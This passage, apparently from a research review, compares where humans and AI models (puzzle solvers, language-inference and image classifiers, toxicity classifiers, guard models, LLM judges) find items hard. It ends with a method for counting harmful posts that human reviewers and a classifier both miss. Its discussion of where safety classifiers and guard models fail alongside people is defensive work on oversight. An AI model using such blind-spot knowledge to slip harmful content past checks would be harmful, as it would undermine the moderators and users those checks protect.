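The Rasch model predicts that a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. If the puzzles have the same difficulties for models as for people, the ratio of a model's odds of success on easy puzzles to its odds on hard ones should stay about constant as models improve. The last column below gives this ratio, calculated from the published accuracies.

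| Model | All puzzles | All three people wrong | All three people right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 7.0% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 21.3% | 55.8% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 31.4% | 78.9% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 88.8% | 72.5% | 95.3% | 7.7 |

The ratio is higher for stronger models up to about the level of GPT-4.1 and then levels off. Sol is much better than GPT-4.1, but on this scale it improved by about the same amount on the puzzles people failed as on those they solved. One exception to the pattern is GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same series as Sol, which has a ratio of 4.8 with reasoning switched off.

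In Van Noord and Voors' results, a randomly chosen person gets a puzzle wrong 46% of the time. When Fietje is wrong, the person is wrong 47% of the time, so knowing that Fietje failed barely helps predict whether the person did. The figure rises to 62% for GPT-4.1 and 71% for Sol. The person and GPT-4.1 both fail on 25.4% of puzzles, compared with 18.8% if their failures were independent. For the person and Sol, the figures are 8.0% and 5.2%. Better models failed together with people less often, but when they did fail, the person was more likely to be wrong too.

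Word frequency seems to explain part of the overlap. Both people and models did better when the answer was a common word (the rank correlation between word frequency and success was 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models). A solver who rarely comes across a word is less likely to think of it, so people and models could find the same items hard without either copying the other's mistakes.

### Models that learned from annotators and models that did not

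Lalor and colleagues trained their networks on labels from crowd workers similar to the people who took the test. The other studies used general language models, which learned from large amounts of human writing but, as far as we know, not from the answers of the students or puzzle solvers in those studies.

| Study | Human difficulty based on | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lalor and colleagues (2019) | Errors of about 1,000 people | Trained on annotators' labels | 0.33 to 0.50 |
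| Li, Chen and colleagues | Students' exam answers | General | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Tuck and Verma | Misses of 10,000 players per puzzle | General | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Rated level | General | 0.34 |
| Kordi and colleagues | Grade, ratings, length, steps | General | Mostly below 0.3 |

The correlations are somewhat higher for networks trained on annotators' labels, but the ranges overlap, and the tasks and models differ too much for a fair comparison. General models reach correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 without having learned from the people they are compared with, so items can evidently be hard for both people and models even when the models haven't learned those people's mistakes. A team that replaces a trained classifier with a general model and a written guideline shouldn't assume that the model's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors.

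A fairer comparison would use the same posts and the same type of model. One set of models would learn from the ordinary annotators' labels and another from specialists' labels, and a third group of people would take the test. If the first set of models matched the third group's errors more closely than the second set did, the difference would measure what the models had learned from the annotators' mistakes.

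Exam questions and word puzzles also have answers that don't depend on what most people think, so researchers can see when a model correctly answers a question that people got wrong. In language inference and content moderation, the label usually comes from people's votes, so a model can't show the kind of improvement Sol showed on the 43 puzzles.

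## Human disagreement and model uncertainty in language inference and image tasks

Labels in language inference and image tasks usually come from people's votes, so most researchers measure how hard an item is for humans by annotators' disagreement rather than by human error rates. They compare this disagreement with a model's uncertainty, or with how well the model learned the majority label. The correlations are mostly positive and rarely above 0.5.

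### Two pools of models on ChaosNLI

Mickus and colleagues made the fullest comparison on text. They used ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, enough to measure human entropy precisely. They trained classifiers on SNLI or MNLI and tested them on the ChaosNLI items from the same source. The table covers the two pools described earlier, 24 small models and 25 larger ones. It gives the range of rank correlations with human entropy across five label-dependent measures (such as the failure rate) and six label-free ones (such as average entropy).

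| Dataset | Pool | Label-dependent measures | Label-free measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Small models | 0.37 to 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.39 |
| SNLI | Larger models | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| MNLI | Small models | 0.07 to 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| MNLI | Larger models | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

They also found a 72% chance that annotators disagreed more about an SNLI item that most of the small models got wrong than about one that most got right, where 50% would mean no relationship. For the larger models the figure is 67%. On MNLI it is 58% for the small models and 61% for the larger ones.

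The label-dependent figures probably overstate shared difficulty, because the annotators' majority label is also the answer key. This can't explain everything, since average entropy, which doesn't need one, still reached 0.39 for the small models on SNLI.

The label-free figures are probably too low because of the upside-down U described earlier. As the failure rate rose, average entropy increased among SNLI items that most small models got right (a correlation of 0.82) and decreased among those that most got wrong (−0.60).

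This rise and fall is the clearest evidence for Mickus and colleagues' claim that the relationships are neither linear nor monotonic, but it involves two kinds of model measure and no human measure. For people and models, they report that a straight line explains less than 20% of the variance. A correlation of 0.44 implies about 19% (0.44²), so this result shows a weak relationship but doesn't establish that it is curved.

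The very low MNLI figures may partly reflect poor training. Mickus and colleagues did not tune each model, and they trained the MNLI classifiers with a learning rate about fifty times lower than the software's default. Some of the smallest models may have learned little. The researchers think more accurate classifiers might match people better.

Mickus and colleagues also found a weak match for sentiment. They used DynaSent, a collection of sentences with five crowd labels each, and kept only sentences that no annotator had called "mixed", with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral ones. For classifiers trained on the majority labels, the correlations were 0.11 to 0.19 for label-dependent measures and −0.13 to 0.15 for label-free ones. The negative value came from one setting of conformal prediction and disappeared when they trained on the full dataset. Training instead on the share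 of annotators who chose each label raised the correlations a little, but none exceeded 0.23.

### Long sentences and rare words explain very little

People and models might struggle with the same items simply because some texts are long or use unusual words. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage tested this explanation on 3,647 SNLI training items with four labels each. They trained three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, ten times each and recorded their predictions at twelve points during training.

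Annotation entropy correlated at −0.30 with gold-label confidence and at −0.24 with correctness, which is how often the model was right during training. The models tended to do worse on items that annotators disagreed about. Entropy correlated at only 0.06 with variability, which is how much the model's gold-label confidence changed during training, so the high-variability items that dataset cartography calls "ambiguous" were not especially ambiguous to people.

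Toborek and colleagues found that properties of the text itself barely predicted human disagreement or model difficulty. They tested sentence length, word rarity, readability, grammatical complexity and several others, including perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. None had a correlation stronger than 0.10, positive or negative, with human disagreement or any measure of model difficulty. Together, they explained less than 5% of the variance in human disagreement and less than 10% in each model measure.

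On SNLI, the difficulty that people and models share seems to come from deciding how the two sentences relate and where one label ends and the next begins. This may not hold for other kinds of text, because SNLI is based on short photo captions, which leave little room for length or vocabulary to matter. The perplexity result is also weak evidence, because BERT's and GPT-2's perplexity scores had a correlation of only 0.32 and RoBERTa's were unrelated to either. Word frequency mattered for both people and models in the Dutch word puzzles, but the task there was to think of the word.

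### The same statements with a caption and with a photo

The models in these two studies learned from annotators' labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 13 general models that accept text and images on 225 statements from SNLI. The models received a written instruction and no training examples. Five people judged each statement twice, first against a caption and later against the photo that the caption describes.

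The researchers compared each model's entropy with two human measures, disagreement and low self-rated confidence. The median rank correlation was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photos. With only 225 items, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the difference between captions and photos could be due to chance.

Annotators felt fairly confident even on items where they disagreed with each other. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated their confidence at about 5.4 on items where all five agreed and about 4.7 where they split 3 to 2. A model could therefore correctly predict that most people would find an item easy without indicating that they would choose different labels.

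Replacing captions with photos also made the task much harder for the models without clearly making people disagree more. The models matched the majority label on 70% to 91% of statements with captions, but only 45% to 62% with photos. They did worst on statements that the photo contradicted, where no model exceeded 42%.

### Images

Much of the research on images uses CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced this dataset in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They chose such small images partly because people rarely disagree about sharp ones.

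Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is lower for a better match, to measure how well a network's probabilities matched people's label shares. One ordinary network scored 0.25 against the single correct labels and 0.82 against people's label shares. Its probabilities clearly differed from people's answers, but it could still have been uncertain about the same images, because a network that is too confident about everything can rank images by uncertainty exactly as people do.

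Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) made that comparison image by image in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*. They used CIFAR-10H and two datasets with about four to six judgments per image: CIFAR-N, which has similar images, and ImageNet-16H, which has larger photographs with added visual noise. The table gives the correlation between human entropy and model uncertainty, estimated in six ways.

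| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with dropout | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| EUAT (training adjusted to make errors less confident) | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| CALS (training adjusted to improve calibration) | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression (probabilities adjusted after training) | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
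| DEUP (uncertainty that more training data could remove) | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, five of the six methods gave weak but statistically significant correlations between human and model uncertainty. Mendes and colleagues' conclusion that the two are not correlated is therefore too strong for these datasets.

The low correlation on CIFAR-N is hard to explain. Having few labels can't be the whole reason, because ImageNet-16H has just as few. Even training on the share of annotators who chose each label raised the correlation only to 0.09. Without an explanation, it would be unwise to treat this one dataset as evidence that people and models find different images hard.

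Mendes and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the network's uncertainty and human disagreement separately for images that people got right and the network got wrong. It was close to zero, between 0 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.01 and 0.10 on ImageNet-16H.

Two other studies found somewhat higher correlations. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Almost all had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement. The exception, a method for detecting images unlike those in the training data, had a correlation of about zero. That fits DEUP's poor results, since an image can be ambiguous even when it resembles the training data, and more training data won't make it clearer.

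Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of faces for which up to ten people each chose an emotion. The rank correlation between a network's entropy and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight networks gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.57.

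Singh and Pakrashi also found that people gave more than one label to 64% of CIFAR-10H images, and that all eight networks agreed on 78% of those. They call this a critical failure, but they count people as disagreeing even if only one answer out of 51 differs, and random slips in 2% of judgments would be enough to produce the 64%. The networks' shared answer was wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 images where they agreed and people did not.

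The FER+ result is more worrying. People disagreed about 1,195 faces on which all eight networks agreed, and the networks' answer differed from the reference label on 103 of them. The reference label itself may be doubtful for some of those 103.

The networks responded to human disagreement to some extent. On both datasets, they were about three times as likely to split on items where people split as on items where people didn't (22% versus 7% on CIFAR-10H, and 54% versus 19% on FER+).

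### Why the figures vary

With few labels per item, chance affects measured disagreement and weakens its correlation with model uncertainty. In the earlier example with five annotators, the minority share had a reliability of 0.48, which would shrink a correlation to 69% of its true size. With 100 labels, the reliability would be about 0.95 and the correlation would be 97% of its true size. If DynaSent's labels were as noisy as those in the five-annotator example, its best correlation for ordinary training, 0.19, would be about 0.27 without the noise. But FER+ gives higher correlations than CIFAR-10H with far fewer labels per image, so other causes must matter at least as much.

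One of these is the range of difficulty in the sample. ChaosNLI, for example, leaves out the clearest SNLI and MNLI items. If a sample has u times the original spread of human disagreement, a correlation r becomes roughly

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

Halving the spread would reduce a correlation of 0.40 to 0.21. In ImageNet-16H, by contrast, the added noise makes images harder for both people and networks, which can raise the correlation. Annotators also disagree much more on FER+ than on CIFAR-10H, with an average entropy of 0.25 compared with 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

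The tasks differ too. People can reasonably read the same face differently, while most CIFAR-10H images show one clear object. Singh and Pakrashi also point out that the FER+ networks were trained on majority votes and the CIFAR-10H networks on single labels. Because both the tasks and the training labels differ, this comparison can't separate their effects.

DEUP shows that changing the uncertainty measure can reduce a correlation from 0.35 to 0.02 on the same images. The type of correlation also matters, because a few highly disputed items can have a large effect on Pearson's correlation, which Mendes and colleagues and Toborek and colleagues used. The other studies used rank correlations.

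Tied ranks also limit how high a rank correlation can be. If annotators are unanimous on a share u of items and the rest all differ in how disputed they are, the maximum is √(1 − u³). That is 0.98 for CIFAR-10H, where annotators are unanimous on 36% of images, so ties explain little there. If they were unanimous on 90%, the maximum would be 0.52. Mucsányi and colleagues note that ties keep the maximum below 1 on ImageNet but don't know how far below.

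Some studies score items that the model trained on and may have memorised. This may partly explain why Toborek and colleagues' correlation, with a magnitude of 0.30, is lower than those Mickus and colleagues found on unseen SNLI items. However, having four labels per item instead of 100 could explain the difference by itself.

### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 says about one item

Two checks can miss many of the same inputs even when the correlation is this low. In the first section's example, where the same tenth of harmful inputs is hard for both checks, the correlation between a person's misses and the classifier's is 0.31, but the joint miss rate is six times what independence predicts. The studies in this section correlate human disagreement with model uncertainty, or with errors against the majority label, so their figures can't be converted into a joint miss rate.

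A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 between human disagreement and model uncertainty only weakly predicts how uncertain the model will be about a single item. The table shows where the 10% of items that people disagree on most would rank by model uncertainty, assuming the two measures follow a bivariate normal distribution.

| Correlation | In the model's most uncertain tenth | In the half the model is more certain about |
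|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 23% |

With a correlation of 0.4 between human disagreement and model uncertainty, a team that sent the tenth of posts with the highest model uncertainty to extra reviewers would find highly disputed posts there nearly three times as often as in a random sample. It would still miss almost three quarters of the highly disputed posts.

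Singh and Pakrashi's results show the same problem in real data. The eight networks' average confidence was above 0.95 on 84% of CIFAR-10H images. People disagreed less about those images than about the rest, but there were so many that they accounted for nearly two thirds of the human disagreement in the dataset. High confidence therefore makes human disagreement about an image less likely but doesn't rule it out.

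## Human disagreement and classifier errors on toxic and unsafe content

Classifiers tend to make more errors on toxic posts and unsafe prompts that annotators disagree about, but the relationship is moderate at best. Studies of captions and photographs find much the same pattern. Most studies of toxic and unsafe content score the classifier against the annotators' labels, so some of the relationship may come from the scoring.

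### Three toxicity datasets

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained RoBERTa on three collections of social media posts. They compared each post's gold-label confidence (the average probability the model gave the training label over five epochs) with the share of annotators who chose the majority label. They then repeated the comparison with DisCo, a model that predicts each annotator's label separately.

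| Dataset | What annotators judged | Labels per post | Correlation, RoBERTa | Correlation, DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | Whether a tweet is offensive | 5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether the author meant to offend | 3.2 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Whether a post is hateful, neutral or supportive | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

RoBERTa was trained on only one label per post, with no information about how many annotators had agreed on it. It was still less confident in that label when the annotators were divided.

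The scoring alone could produce a correlation this large. In the earlier example, a faultless classifier scored against the majority of five annotators also showed a false correlation of 0.44. RoBERTa did make real mistakes, so its correlation probably reflects both shared difficulty and the scoring.

Some of the training labels look wrong. Anand and colleagues list posts where RoBERTa assigned low confidence to the training label and DisCo assigned high confidence to a label chosen by a minority of annotators. They think the minority was right about these posts. The majority had called one of them, a joke about a church shooting, inoffensive. Another, a homophobic post telling its target to burn in hell, had the training label "supportive".

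That second post comes from Measuring Hate Speech, whose creators used a Rasch model to combine annotators' ratings of ten aspects of each post, such as insult and dehumanisation, into one score. Anand and colleagues divided the scores into three training labels instead of taking a majority vote. The same annotators still determine both the label and the measured agreement, so the scoring problem remains.

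Elisa Leonardelli and colleagues built the Multi-Domain Agreement dataset in 2021 and sorted its tweets by whether annotator agreement was unanimous, mild or low. Anand and colleagues compared RoBERTa's confidence, but not its error rate, across levels of agreement, so their results don't show how often it misclassified the tweets annotators disagreed on most.

### Models that predict each annotator

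DisCo's correlations are slightly higher but harder to interpret. DisCo has a separate confidence value for each annotator's label, and these values are usually lower for minority labels. Posts that divide annotators have more minority labels, which lowers the average confidence for those posts even if they are no harder for DisCo.

Suppose a model always gives the majority label a probability of 0.9, and five annotators split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on equal numbers of posts. The model's confidence is 0.9 for every majority label and 0.1 for every minority label. Across individual labels, the correlation between annotator agreement on a post and the model's confidence is 0.41, although the model treats every post the same.

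Anand and colleagues also looked at posts where RoBERTa's average confidence in the majority label, which it was trained on, was below 0.5. On these posts, DisCo was more confident in minority labels than in majority ones, the reverse of its usual pattern. They conclude that DisCo learns from opinions that a majority vote discards. But in the two datasets with only two labels, RoBERTa must also have given the minority label the higher average probability on these posts. The reversal may mostly show that the two models make similar predictions on them.

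Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) also modelled annotators individually in *Dealing with Disagreements*. They trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 annotators labelled each post, and the main version of the model had a separate output for each annotator. If a share p of the outputs are "hate", the model's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which ranges from 0 to 0.25.

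This measure correlated with annotator disagreement at about 0.47, more strongly than did uncertainty estimated from an ordinary classifier's probabilities or from dropout. The true relationship may well be stronger, because three labels give only a rough measure of how divided people are.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also compared uncertainty with errors, counting a prediction as an error when it differed from the majority label. Average uncertainty was 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.170 for incorrect ones. Among posts that the model classified as not hateful, it averaged 0.040 when the majority label was also not hateful and 0.141 when the majority label was hateful.

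The model's uncertainty about the hateful posts it missed was mostly either high or low, so sending only uncertain posts to reviewers would not catch them all. Some of the missed posts were clear to people. For example, all the annotators labeled one post endorsing Nazism as hateful, but the model did so in only 44% of its outputs.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that a "not hateful" prediction with high uncertainty is very likely to be wrong. That doesn't follow from the averages, because harmless posts are much more common than hateful ones. Suppose 8% of posts are hateful and the model misses 40% of them. If half of those misses are highly uncertain, but only 5% of its correct "not hateful" predictions are, about a quarter of the highly uncertain "not hateful" predictions are wrong. That is still far above the 3.5% error rate for all its "not hateful" predictions, so uncertainty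 would be useful for choosing posts to review.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and these results say little about how current safety classifiers behave.

### Why the same corpus gives a much lower correlation

Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the Gab posts again, along with Reddit comments labelled for emotion and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and correlated the entropy of each model's predictions with the entropy of the annotators' labels. The table gives averages over the three models.

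| Method | Emotion | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing (training targets made slightly less certain) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Trained on the share of annotators who chose each label | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Ensembles did best overall among the methods that used only majority labels, though dropout did slightly better on hate speech. The test set has only about 700 hate speech posts, so each of the hate speech correlations has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. The first four are barely distinguishable from zero or from one another.

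The hate speech figures are far below the 0.47 that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found on the same corpus. Their use of individual annotators' labels explains part of the gap, but they also describe the correlations for an ordinary classifier and for dropout as moderate.

One likely reason is that Alies and colleagues cut the corpus to 4,674 posts, half of them hateful. If they kept every hateful post, only about 8% of the full corpus is hateful. Most of the other posts are probably so plainly harmless that annotators agree and the classifier is certain. A correlation over the full corpus could then be quite high even if people and the classifier struggled with different hateful posts.

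Training may also have contributed. Alies and colleagues trained most of their models for 14 epochs, and the hate speech training set had only about 3,300 posts. That could easily make a classifier very confident about every post, leaving little variation in entropy to compare with human disagreement.

Training on the share of annotators who chose each label raised the hate speech correlation to 0.38. But this model had learned directly how annotators split on similar posts, so its entropy is partly a prediction of their disagreement.

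The methods trained on majority labels were not much use for identifying individual posts that divide annotators. Alies and colleagues classed a post as ambiguous if its human entropy was high, which in practice meant almost any disagreement, and used the models' entropy to predict which posts were ambiguous. On hate speech, the ensemble was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 46% for calling every post unambiguous.

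People and models were much more alike in the kinds of comment they confused. Alies and colleagues list the model's ten most common confusions between emotions, such as "neutral" for "approval", and the ten pairs of labels that annotators most often gave to the same comment. Nine of the model's ten confusions also appear on the human list, although Alies and colleagues put the overlap at half.

### People and reasoning models on the same moderation choices

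In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) found a similar difference between kinds of decision and single decisions. He showed each of 1,854 people 15 pairs of made-up social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts differed in the slur they contained, if any, and in features such as topic, author and number of likes. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged the same pairs. They included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and two smaller models from 2026.

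Davidson compared how long people took with how much text the models wrote before answering. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. Human time and the length of the models' text correlated weakly for single decisions, but the correlation rose sharply when he averaged over similar pairs.

| Pairs grouped by | Number of groups | Correlation across the six models | Highest correlation possible given noise in human times |
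|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| Slurs, topics and authors | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

A single response time depends on many things besides the difficulty of the choice, such as reading speed and distraction. Each of the 28 averages covers nearly 1,000 decisions, so most of this noise cancels out and the effect of the slurs remains.

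Suppose the combination of slurs explains a share A of the variation in people's times and a share B of the variation in the models' reasoning length. If the averages for each combination correlate at ρ, and the rest of the variation in one measure is unrelated to the rest in the other, the correlation for single decisions is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{AB}.$$

With ρ = 0.9, A = 5% and B = 70%, this gives 0.17, which is in the range Davidson found. The same data can therefore give 0.17 for single decisions and 0.9 for averages.

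Averaging helps only if the pairs in a group share something that affects difficulty. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because random grouping averages out the real differences along with the noise.

At all three levels of grouping, the correlations are about 80% to 95% of the highest possible value, so noise in the human times explains most of the rise from one level to the next. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell from the study how well models and people match on the difficulty of a particular pair beyond the features Davidson varied.

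Like the general models in the exam and puzzle studies, these models were not trained on the participants' answers, so such training can't explain the match.

Davidson measured effort rather than error, however, and a decision can take effort without being wrong. People took longest when neither post contained a slur or both were only mildly offensive. Choosing the worse of two harmless posts is hard, but that doesn't mean either would be hard to judge alone. The pairs also had no correct answer, so a slow response can't be counted as a mistake.

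On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time. On the fifth where it reasoned most, they agreed 51% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. People and models found the same kinds of pair hard but often chose differently on them. If a person and a model both checked posts, they could still miss many of the same harmful posts, since each would miss a large share of the hard ones, but the second check would also catch some that the first had missed.

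### A model judge and divided annotators

Many developers now also use language models to grade the output of other models. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested such judges on UPHELD, a dataset of conversations by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternative next turns, and five annotators compared each alternative with the original for content and style and marked whether it was a reasonable reply. The dataset concerns the quality of conversation, not harm.

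A judge that gave yes-or-no answers matched the annotators' most common score on 93% of items where all five agreed, 80% where three or four did, and 75.5% where only two did. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty.

Part of the fall would happen with any rater, because a score that only two of five annotators chose is a weak standard. Individual annotators matched the most common score on 100%, 69% and 47% of the items in the same three groups. A judge that scored replies from 1 to 5 matched it on 63%, 38% and 34%. The judge did much worse than the annotators on the items where they all agreed, so disagreement among people can't explain all its failures.

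### Doubtful labels in tests of guard models

A guard model is a classifier that checks the prompts people send to an AI chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, for harmful material. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (*GLiGuard*, 2026) built a small one and looked through some of its apparent errors on five sets of test prompts. They concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or wrong labels, though they didn't count these errors.

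Some of the prompts labelled safe in the tests do look harmful, including a request for a hit man and a question about how to poison a drink without arousing suspicion. Some harmless prompts are also labelled unsafe. One is a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, the hobbit from *The Lord of the Rings*. Others are fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had apparently judged after seeing the whole conversation. A reviewer who saw only the fragment could not tell that the conversation was harmful and would probably label it safe too.

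Zaratiana and colleagues were judging their own model and knew its answers, which may have made them too ready to blame the labels. They also examined only cases where the model and the label disagreed, so they would have missed harmful prompts that both got wrong.

The model also made real mistakes, such as failing to flag requests for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and a blog presenting anorexia as healthy. Most people would immediately recognise these as harmful, so such errors lower the difficulty covariance. The model also missed harmful requests hidden in long stories or role-play, which a hurried reviewer might also miss.

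*Paved with True Intents* collected new human labels for prompts that were hard for classifiers. It trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training prompts in WildGuardMix and applied them to the rest. It kept the prompts whose predicted probability of being harmful, averaged across the classifiers, was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels.

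Agreement between the students was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. If they called about half the prompts harmful, two students gave the same label about 78% of the time. The study has no comparison group of prompts on which the classifiers were confident, so we don't know whether people disagree more where classifiers are unsure. The students could flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label, or if they preferred not to label it. The researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly because of these flags. If many of the flagged prompts were ambiguous, removing them made agreement look higher than it was.

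The new labels changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which are written to disguise what the user wants, 18.7% went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. The researchers suggest that automated labellers missed disguised harm more often than people did.

That explanation raises the question of who made the original labels. Zaratiana and colleagues trained their model on the same source and describe the source's safety labels as human. If software made the labels, a guard model trained on them may learn mistakes that human reviewers don't make. It could then share fewer misses with the reviewers than a classifier trained on reviewers' labels would. An auditor should therefore find out where a guard model's training labels came from before assuming that it has learned to miss what people miss.

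Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label chatbot replies from the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two models, including pairs from the same developer, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. The researchers expect people to disagree at least as much, because earlier research found more disagreement among human annotators than among models, but they didn't test this on BeaverTails.

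### No count of shared misses

No study in this section measures how often people and a guard model miss the same harmful items, judged against a separate reference. Davidson had people and models judge the same pairs, but the pairs had no right answer. Zaratiana and colleagues scored a guard model without individual human judgments for comparison. *Paved with True Intents* used the human judgments as the new reference labels, so they couldn't also be scored against that reference.

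*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides suitable human data on 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. After the researchers removed careless raters, every conversation had safety ratings from 104 people and a separate label from a trust and safety expert. With that many raters, an estimate of how hard one conversation is for humans has a 95% margin of error of at most about ±0.10. Running a guard model on the same conversations would supply the classifier results needed for the comparison, without any new human labels.

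The result would need careful interpretation because some raters misunderstood the task. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a set of simple rules to each rater's answers and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions were unclear on both points.

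Raters who react to the user's words will call many safe replies unsafe, but they will rarely miss an unsafe reply to a harmful message. Unsafe replies would then look easier for humans than they are for reviewers who judge the reply alone, and the number of misses that humans share with the guard model might also look lower.

The conversations also come from deliberate attempts to provoke a chatbot, so the types of harm in them may be more or less common than in ordinary use. Counting misses on DICES could show whether people and a guard model tend to miss the same replies, but it wouldn't show how often both would miss the same reply in a live system.

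## Counting how often both checks miss the same harmful input

To find out how often human reviewers and a classifier both miss a harmful post, a team has to collect both verdicts on the same harmful posts and count the joint misses. The correlation between human disagreement and model uncertainty doesn't measure this, because both checks may still block a post when disagreement and uncertainty are high, or pass a coded insult when they are low.

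### Setting up the count

If 3% of posts are harmful, specialists must label about 33,000 random posts to find 1,000 harmful ones. A cheaper method is to first sort all posts into groups using information the team already has, such as the classifier's score, the topic or user reports. The team then samples more heavily from groups that probably contain hard-to-judge harmful posts, and weights each sampled post by the number of live posts it represents.

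In the easy/hard example from the first section, a tenth of harmful posts are hard. A sample of 500 easy and 500 hard harmful posts would contain about 100 joint misses, a raw rate of 10%, which is about five times the true rate of 2.02%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of live harmful posts corrects this. The standard error is then 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a random sample of 1,000 harmful posts. A random sample would need more than five times as many posts to match that standard error.

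The sample must include posts that both checks passed and no user reported. Posts that either check blocked are easy to collect, but none of them is a joint miss.

Specialists then set the reference labels without seeing the result of either check, and the team keeps the posts they label harmful. It removes any posts that were in the classifier's training data, along with near-copies of them. Reviewers from the ordinary pool judge the remaining posts without seeing the classifier's output, and the team runs the classifier on the same posts at its live threshold.

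Reviewers may look harder if they know that half the posts in a batch are harmful. Strigini and colleagues raise this concern about trials in which people read mammograms, because cancer is far more common in those trials than in routine screening, where fewer than 1% of women have it. Mixing the test posts into the reviewers' normal queue avoids most of the problem.

### Thirty joint misses in a thousand

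Suppose the result for 1,000 harmful posts, after any weighting, is this:

| | Classifier misses | Classifier catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person misses | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Person catches | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

If the two checks failed independently, both would miss 1,000 × 10% × 8%, or 8 posts. They actually miss 30, which is 3.75 times as many. People miss 37.5% of the posts that the classifier misses, compared with 10% of all harmful posts. Dividing the first percentage by the second also gives 3.75, the ratio that Ghanem proposes as a measure of dependence.

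The correlation between the person's misses and the classifier's is only 0.27, which many researchers would call weak. But how much a correlation matters depends on how rare misses are. If the two checks have miss rates a and b, and their misses have correlation r, then

$$\frac{P(\text{both miss})}{ab} = 1 + r\sqrt{\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{ab}}.$$

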